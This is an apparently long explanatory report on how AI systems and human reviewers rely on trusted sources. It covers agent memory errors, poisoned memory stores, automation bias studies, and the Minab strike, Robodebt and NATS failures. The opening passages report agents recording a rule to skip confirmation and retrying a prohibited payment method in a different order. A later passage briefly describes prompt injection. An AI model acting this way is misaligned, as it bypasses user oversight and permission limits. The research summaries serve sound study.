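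Agents can also make other errors when they write notes. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to do one task without checking first, and the agent records a general rule not to ask for confirmation. An agent may also combine plausible facts into a conclusion that none of them supports. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), models that checked new notes rejected such conclusions inconsistently. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries a prohibited payment method, blames the failure on the order of its steps and saves advice to try again in a different order.

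False records in a store can multiply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, simulated agents that answer questions from a store and add each answer to it. They seeded the stores with false records and never deleted anything. The more false records an agent retrieved, the more likely it was to write another, so most runs ended with a store that was either largely true or almost entirely false. Accepting only new records that agreed with existing ones made the problem worse when most existing records were false. Because the stores were artificial, the results do not show how often real ones fail.

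Evidence is mixed on whether labelling notes with their origin helps. Bronder's "unchecked" field did not help, and an "unverified" tag in Kwon's tests still let through many unauthorised requests. When Kwon's models were told outright not to trust the memory, they referred every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. In Zhan and colleagues' full test, by contrast, labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before. Their labels separated memories that could authorise an action from those that could only inform it. This distinction may be easier for a model to apply than a general warning, though the studies also used different tasks and models.

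A second source worked better than a warning in Kwon's experiments. When the three models he tested could compare the memory with an official directory, they made the right decision every time. However, the directory in the experiments was always correct, while a real one might contain the same outdated entry as the memory.

### When favouring an authority makes sense

If a hospital and a lifestyle blog disagree about a drug, and an AI model knows nothing else, it should usually follow the hospital. To do this, it must recognise which sources have authority. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) measured how well five models do so. Its main test used 10,000 web domains ranked by PageRank, which scores a site by how many important pages link to it.

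When two domains were far apart in the ranking, four of the five models picked the higher one at least 98% of the time from the names alone. The fifth often failed to answer in the required format. On closely ranked pairs, the four were right only 24% to 52% of the time. Adding text from the websites raised this to 64% to 84% but made the models worse at the easy pairs. A model can therefore tell a national health service from a hobby site but may choose wrongly between two official-looking sites.

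Yao and colleagues found that five AI models answered questions more accurately when they favoured authoritative sources. The study used 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. One model answered 58.3% correctly when it used all ten pages, 76.7% when it used only the page from the source it had rated most authoritative, and 51.7% when it used the most relevant page instead. These results support weighting sources by reliability as a safeguard.

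The size of the gain probably depends on the questions. The researchers chose subjects on which minor websites often give plausible but wrong answers, so the test suited this method. PageRank is also an imperfect measure of authority. A respected specialist's blog may score lower than a news aggregator, and some official sites score poorly because few pages link to them.

Authority also depends on the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for medical papers, but in only 19% for papers on computer vision. This is sensible because the journal's editors are experts in medicine. Applying the same judgement within a single source is harder for a model. For example, a model that always ranks a company register first will get a company's registration number right but may name a director who has since resigned.

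An institution's standing can also hide its errors. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they note that lobbyists can capture an agency and that marginalised people may be more credible than an official account of them. A model that favours official sources by default should at least report when other sources disagree, so that a person can look at both. Hiding instructions in a document is an attack known as prompt injection, and a model should not obey such instructions just because the document carries an authoritative name.

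## Automation bias and the human reviewer

Organisations often have a person review an AI system's output, and some laws require it. A reviewer can catch errors that nobody checked for earlier, but only if her evidence reveals them. In the lender example, 101 of 1,000 answers were wrong, 25 of them because the register was false or out of date. A reviewer who compares answers with the register cannot find those 25. If she catches half of the other 76, 63 wrong answers remain. She may not catch even half, because people tend to check less when they have an automated aid.

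### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. They make errors of commission when they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking other available evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it. The bank employee makes an error of omission if she misses a warning that the payment assistant left out of its summary, and an error of commission if she repeats the assistant's false statement that a payment has gone through.

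*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. She ran it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, and they published it in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target in a simple flight simulator. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail, but said that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events in the eight flights, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

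| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance because it was usually right, but it also led students to miss events that others easily noticed without it. A manager who looked only at the overall score would approve the aid without learning about the new errors. The students followed the aid even though they believed it missed more events than it did. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

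Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today reports that almost all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other signs of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka then examined whether people see the contrary evidence and dismiss it, or fail to look. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The researchers varied how reliable they told students the computer and the gauges were. Students generally followed whichever was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly failed to look at the gauges, so a reviewer may need to be shown the evidence.

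### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether expertise protects people from automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

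| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

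The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the table does not show how they would have done alone. The gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The radiologist study is strong evidence that experienced professionals are susceptible to automation bias, but it cannot show how often this causes errors in hospitals.

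In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from British breast screening examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. Such errors of omission are hard to prevent because there is no alert for the reader to question. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

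Very experienced readers were less swayed by AI errors than inexperienced ones in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans. In some scans, the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. The study averaged only three readers per experience level, so individual differences could explain much of this pattern.

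### Physicians advised by language models

A language model can support a wrong diagnosis with a fluent argument, which may be harder to dismiss than a wrong rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of the effect of such errors, held in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

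Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, scores on them were about 28 points lower on average. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

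*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that retrieves medical texts and cites them. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own answer.

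The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, a physician had answered correctly alone and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they judged that no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

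The difference is large, but it comes from few cases, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its citations more generously. No cited passage could have established a wrong answer, so physicians may have thought a passage proved more than it did because it was about the right disease or drug. Asking physicians to read the evidence was not enough to protect them from accepting wrong answers.

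Reviewers can also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions. A reviewer who rejected all advice would avoid errors of commission but lose the benefit of the system.

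### Why some studies report very low rates

Other studies report much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

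Half of the estimates had a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. Experts with more experience relied less on the AI.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 91.7% with the AI and 83.2% without it. There were only 12 pairs (0.2%) in which a pathologist who was right without the AI adopted a wrong diagnosis from it. The researchers call this "strict erroneous-AI adoption harm".

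Both figures help in judging the total harm, but neither measures the chance that a reviewer will accept a wrong answer, because they count all AI-assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right. The AI in the lung trial was wrong in only 120 readings. In 93 of those (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake. However, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of the 93, so the AI often failed to correct an error rather than causing one.

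A better measure of how well reviewers resist wrong advice counts only the cases in which the reviewer was right without the AI's help and the AI was wrong. Guo and colleagues do not report the number of such cases, but their other figures imply at most 39: 12 in which the pathologist adopted the AI's mistake, up to 26 in which the final diagnosis was correct, and possibly one in which it was wrong in another way. Pathologists therefore lost at least 12 of 39 correct diagnoses, or 31%. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study lost 17 of 48, or 35%.

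| Measure | Guo and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost when the AI was wrong | At least 12 | 17 |
| Share of all AI-assisted decisions | 0.2% of 5,264 | 2.3% of 736 |
| Share of cases where the reviewer was right alone and the AI was wrong | At least 31% of at most 39 | 35% of 48 |

By this measure, the pathologists may have been no better than the physicians at resisting wrong advice. The total harm was about ten times lower in the lung trial mainly because the AI there was rarely wrong when the pathologist was right. The counts are small, and some of the 12 losses may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists changed 20 other correct diagnoses to wrong ones without adopting a mistake from the AI, so their judgement varied somewhat between readings regardless of its advice.

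Definitions of automation bias also differ. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the doctor would have been wrong without the AI. By that definition, the rate in the lung trial would be 77.5% instead of 0.2%.

A more accurate AI system gives reviewers fewer wrong answers to catch, but may also make them less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a reviewer would get 1,000 cases right alone, and an AI system is wrong in 50 of them. If she accepts 30% of those errors, she makes 15 mistakes because of the AI. If the system improves to 10 errors but she now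 accepts 60% of them, she makes 6, so the better system is still safer overall even though she catches a smaller share of its errors.

Automation bias also depends on the participants and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because they had more reason to check. However, the trials of physicians show that experts still make these errors.

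People also check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but a physician who checks a diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning.

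### Does a trusted feed make reviewers less careful?

Few of these studies varied the reputation of the data that the AI used, so applying their findings to trusted feeds requires some inference. Dratsch and colleagues made their system credible by having it give 10 correct suggestions, not by linking it to a respected source. Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks that their system cited so that physicians would judge the text rather than the institution behind it.

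Two other experiments come closer to testing whether trust in data passes to the AI system that uses it. In one, reviewed by Sánchez, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This experiment varied the adviser's reputation, not the data's. Skitka's aircraft scenario varied the stated reliability of the gauges, and students used that information sensibly. But they also had a reliability figure for the computer, whereas a bank employee may know that Swift is reliable and have no figure for the AI assistant.

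Studies have found that people check an automated aid less when it has a record of accuracy, and that members of the public trust AI answers somewhat more when they see sources. A reviewer may therefore expect fewer errors from an AI that uses a respected feed, and check it less. These studies do not show whether this effect occurs, or how large it is among professionals.

### Training and instructions to check

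In a second simulator experiment, Skitka compared three kinds of training. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, always with the aid. Skitka told some that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. The rest also had to check every instruction, and they learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
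|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with training about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the training about errors made a significant difference, and even the students who received it followed 43% of the wrong instructions. This training did not reduce errors of omission, possibly because an instruction gives people an occasion to check, but nothing prompts them to check when the system gives no instruction.

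Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor adding a second crew member had any effect on either kind of error. The second crew member was also responsible for watching the instruments but had to solve arithmetic problems at the same time. Requiring a second signature at a bank could be just as ineffective if both employees are busy and read the same AI summary.

The trial in Pakistan shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, it cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups identified military targets with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which could reflect their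 training in military technology and AI, or the kind of people who apply to West Point or volunteer for such a study.

### Making reviewers feel accountable

In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that people who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias, though his study did not test this. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid was now responsible for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. This fits Dratsch's suggestion, but students who had stopped watching for other reasons may have explained it that way afterwards.

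Accountability helps only if the reviewer can check the summary. An employee who must sign off on a summary she cannot interpret has a reason to worry about errors but no way to find them. She might refuse to sign or ask a specialist, but if the bank discourages both, she will probably accept the summary.

### Recording an opinion first

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer has to examine the evidence herself. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance. Deciding first also gives the organisation a record of when the AI changed a reviewer's mind, which makes harmful changes easier to count.

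In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested with 70 clinicians whether it matters if they see a customised GPT-4's analysis before or after giving their own. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources alone, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

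This result doesn't refute the earlier research, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice. When an AI system is usually right, people can score well by following it, even if they become worse at noticing its mistakes. The researchers also designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

In the same study, when clinicians went first, the AI received their diagnoses along with the case and tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. To get a more independent second opinion, an organisation should hide the reviewer's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

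Reviewers may abandon their own opinion even after recording it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered alone first, but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the system was wrong.

### Explanations that make checking easier

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Sánchez warns that many systems produce an explanation after the prediction, and that it may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

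An explanation is most useful if it leads the reviewer to evidence she can understand. Suppose the payment assistant says a payment has gone through because "the bank has accepted it and completed settlement". This sounds reasonable but repeats the assistant's mistake. If the screen instead shows the official meaning of the code ACSP, the reviewer can see within seconds that the summary is wrong.

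## Official records that are out of date or used for the wrong purpose

Showing a reviewer the official record helps her catch a mistake only if the record is right for her decision. A genuine record can mislead her because the facts have changed since someone wrote it, or because it covers something other than what she needs to know. Software can also misread a record that is correct, current and suitable. These problems contributed to a missile strike in Iran, a welfare scandal in Australia and an air traffic breakdown in the UK. As far as is publicly known, nobody tampered with the data in any of these cases.

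### A school on a list of military targets

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in conflicts, counted at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the US is the only participant in the war known to have Tomahawks.

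The US government has not accepted responsibility. In May, Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the incident correlated with a US strike, but did not say the US was at fault. President Trump said in June that he did not think the US had done it, and later said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces could have caused it. However, officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible. Most of what is known about the database error also comes from unnamed officials, so it is less certain than the findings of a published inquiry would be.

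The school building once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the two on one site, and images from 2016 show the school with its own entrance and a fence separating it from the base. According to a New York Times report that Airwars quotes, officers at Central Command still created the target coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the US military's main target database.

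Accounts differ on how the building was listed in the record. Most reports describe a naval facility or base, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to one person familiar with the strike, officials had identified the building as a factory. If that is right, the record may never have been accurate, and its age would be only part of the problem.

An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites a US official who similarly said that one analyst had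 identified the building as a school but the people who developed targets did not know.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Linking the analyst's tool to either database might have let a target developer see the note, but someone would still have had to compare it with the older entry and decide which was right.

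US targeting doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

Vetting would have helped only if the people doing it had looked beyond the target database. According to Airwars, Reuters found that the school had years of photographs on its website and an entry in a local business listing. Satellite images from the months before the strike showed playground markings.

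Checking another official record might not have helped. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, but Wes Bryant, a former official in the office that was updating them, told the Associated Press that they were well known to be out of date. He said the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. If a site is missing from an old no-strike list and present on an old target list, the two records seem to agree, although neither shows what is there now.

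### Warnings that the records were old

In July 2026 Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the software used to develop targets.

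According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), in which China's state news agency, Xinhua, summarizes CNN's reporting, both MIDB and MARS indicated that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. With little time, officers and analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed to threaten US forces most. Many lower-priority records stayed as they were, and some of them relied on ten-year-old information.

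The 2019 note was about what had changed at this site, and apparently no commander saw it. The warnings showed that records were old, but nothing in the reports suggests that the warnings identified which buildings had changed. A commander who saw a warning therefore had a reason to check the school building, but did not know what a check would find.

Out-of-date records are easy to overlook because they stay the same while the world changes. Suppose 1% of the buildings on a list change use each year and nobody updates the list. If every entry was right at first, about 1% are wrong after one year and 9.6% after ten. The list still comes from the same agency and looks just as official, but a test of its accuracy in the first year would be a poor guide to its accuracy in the tenth.

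Updating the records of mobile targets first makes sense if the aim is to protect troops, since a launcher may move within hours. But a building's record can also go out of date, even though the building stays where it is. The coordinates of the Minab building were still accurate when the description of its use was out of date. A priority order based on how often targets move will therefore leave out the records of buildings that have become schools, clinics or homes, where a mistake can kill many civilians.

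The military also appears to have been slow to learn from the mistake. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official told Cohen that a separate investigation was meant to replace this stage. The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, but other sources said only a handful of officers could see the interviews with service members. If so, people preparing new strikes could not use the interviews to look for similar errors in other records.

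No official findings were public by October 2026. Members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) that the Defense Department had neither released findings nor acknowledged responsibility. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported later that month that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections.

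### What is known about AI's role in the strike

Many people suspected AI soon after the strike because the US military was using it in the campaign. The military's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other data and helps personnel plan strikes. Maven also uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a more limited role, in which Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

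Neither account establishes that Maven or Claude suggested the school, ranked it or summarised a document about it. Officials told The New York Times that they considered the error a human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that critics wrongly blamed AI. Former military officials told him that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", selected in advance from a list that people had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would also have reviewed the target in the day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

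This argument convincingly explains where the bad record came from. The building had changed use about a decade earlier, and the analyst's note had failed to reach the database years before the war. Albergotti also suggests that AI probably wouldn't have made the same mistake, since it could have compared the images or searched the internet. That depends on its instructions. It might well have found the school's site if it had searched the web, but it would have repeated the old entry if it had read only the target database.

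In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof also blames the process for selecting targets, but she warns that AI lets bad data do damage faster and on a larger scale. If 2% of the records on a target list are out of date, a list of 50 targets contains one such record on average, and a list of 1,000 contains 20. Software that helps officers approve more targets without helping them verify more records therefore increases the number of mistakes, even if it copies every record perfectly.

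It is not known whether this happened at Minab. Commanders were reportedly in a hurry, but no public evidence shows how much of that pressure came from the pace that Maven made possible. Automation bias could have affected the reviewers only if they were looking at an automated recommendation, and nobody has established that they were.

### Annual income turned into fortnightly income

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The tax data behind it was genuine and generally accurate, but the scheme averaged people's annual income to estimate what they had earned each fortnight, which annual figures cannot show. Updating the records would not have prevented this failure.

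Australia's tax office needs to know a person's annual earnings, which employers report. The welfare agency, Centrelink, needs fortnightly figures because most working-age benefits depend on fortnightly income. For years Centrelink had compared the tax office's records with its own to find people who might have under-reported their earnings. An annual total can show that a case deserves a closer look, but not which weeks the person worked.

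Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff usually investigated a mismatch themselves and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, Centrelink asked recipients to explain the mismatch, and later had them do so online. If they did not reply or could not supply the details, the system divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

A simplified example shows how this created false debts. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and receives no benefits. In January she loses her job, claims a benefit and correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

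| Period | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| July to December, 13 fortnights without benefits | A$1,000 | A$500 |
| January to June, 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$500 |
| Total for the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the averaged figures imply that Centrelink overpaid her A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. She receives a demand for A$2,600, although she owes nothing. The annual total is correct in both columns, so an audit of the tax data would find no error. Averaging gives the right fortnightly figures only for people whose income is the same all year, but many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or fluctuates.

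The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its *Report* (2023). The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

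Several people recognised the problem early. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised detailed concerns with the head of the agency that ran the scheme. In March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal the ruling to a higher, more public body, and it kept averaging in other cases. It relied on averages alone until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

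Robodebt was simple automation, although people sometimes cite it as a failure of AI. The software compared totals, divided by the number of fortnights and applied a benefit formula, without learning from data or making predictions. An AI assistant could still make the same mistake. If a caseworker asks for a claimant's fortnightly income and the assistant can see only the annual record, it may divide the total by 26 and cite the tax office. The citation would be genuine and the arithmetic correct. A reviewer who checked the answer against the record would find the right total, and would notice the problem only if she asked whether the claimant had worked all year.

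### A valid flight plan that stopped the receiving system

The air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 began with a record that was current and suitable for its purpose. An airline had filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross UK airspace. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, checked the plan against its filing rules, accepted it and passed it to NATS, which manages most UK air traffic. The plan then halted the NATS software that processes flight plans.

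The plan reached NATS with two descriptions of the route. One was the route as the airline had filed it, and the other was a longer list that Eurocontrol's system had generated, with all the points along the way. The NATS software had to extract the UK part of the journey:

1. It used the longer list to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace.
2. It looked for those two points in the airline's original route. It found the entry point, but the exit point was not there, since the rules did not require the airline to include it.
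3. It tried the points after the exit, one by one, until it found a match. The match was the code DVL.
4. In the longer list, DVL stood for Deauville, in northern France. In the original route, it stood for Devils Lake, in North Dakota, which the aircraft would have passed hours before it reached the UK.

The software had therefore matched the exit from UK airspace to a place that came before the entry. It could not extract a route between them and had no instructions for this situation, so it shut itself down instead of passing unreliable data to controllers. The backup system took over, processed the same plan with the same software and shut down too. All this took less than 20 seconds.

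Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which was much slower, and NATS restricted traffic to keep it safe. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to the final report of the independent review that the Civil Aviation Authority commissioned (2024). The software followed fixed rules and used no AI. It had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without meeting this combination of conditions.

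Eurocontrol's acceptance showed only that the plan met its filing rules. Eurocontrol could not have tested whether each recipient's system would interpret the plan correctly. Places far apart can share the same three-letter code, which was a known feature of aviation data. The two uses of DVL caused trouble only because the NATS software matched the letters without comparing the locations.

The backup protected NATS against a broken machine, but it did not help here because it ran the same flawed rules on the same plan.

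The shutdown protected passengers from a more dangerous error by keeping a false route from reaching controllers. The damage came because the software stopped processing all plans over a single one, when it could have set that plan aside for a person to examine and continued with the others. The review also found that recovery took longer than necessary. The engineer on call was working remotely and needed about an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS did not ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure.

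### Who could have noticed

In all three cases the source had provided a real assurance, and someone downstream relied on it for more than it covered.

| | Minab strike | Robodebt | UK air traffic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the source had assured | The DIA's database listed the site as military, on old information | Employers had reported a person's pay for the year | The flight plan met Eurocontrol's filing rules |
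| What the user assumed | The building was still military | The person earned the same amount every fortnight | The same code in both route descriptions meant the same place |
| Who could have noticed | The analyst who flagged the site in 2019, and anyone who checked recent images or the school's website | Recipients, staff, government lawyers and tribunal members, some of whom did notice | People who designed or tested the NATS software |
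| What check existed | Reported warnings to re-verify, and optional vetting that may not have taken place | Recipients could supply payslips or appeal | The software detected an impossible route, but then shut down completely |

Better source data would have prevented only the first failure, because a current record of the Minab site would have shown a school. A more accurate annual tax record would still not have shown fortnightly income, and Eurocontrol's copy of the flight plan was already correct. An organisation that responds to every such failure by asking its supplier for better data will therefore sometimes spend money improving data that was not the problem.

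The analyst knew that the Minab site had changed, but this information apparently did not reach the people who chose the target. A link between databases might have solved that problem. It would not have helped in Australia, where government lawyers knew that averaging was unlawful and senior officials continued it for years despite having the advice.

The most accessible check in Robodebt also depended on the people it was meant to protect, who could correct an averaged income figure by producing payslips. Some of the jobs had ended years earlier, and the employers might no longer exist. A low rate of successful corrections could therefore make the system look accurate when many people lacked the documents. The same problem can arise if an organisation judges an AI system by how many customers complain about its answers.

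The air traffic failure was the easiest to detect because the software stopped. The target record and the debt letters looked like ordinary results and gave no sign of error. An AI assistant that replaced the NATS software might not stop. It could choose the wrong one of two places called DVL and write a clear description of the route, and the controller reading it would get no alarm.

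## Software and data supply-chain attacks

Trusted sources can also fail because someone attacks them. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker breaks into an organisation's supplier, often because this is the easiest way to get something harmful past the organisation's checks. Customers accept the harmful material because it arrives with the supplier's genuine credential. A single break-in can reach every customer the supplier has.

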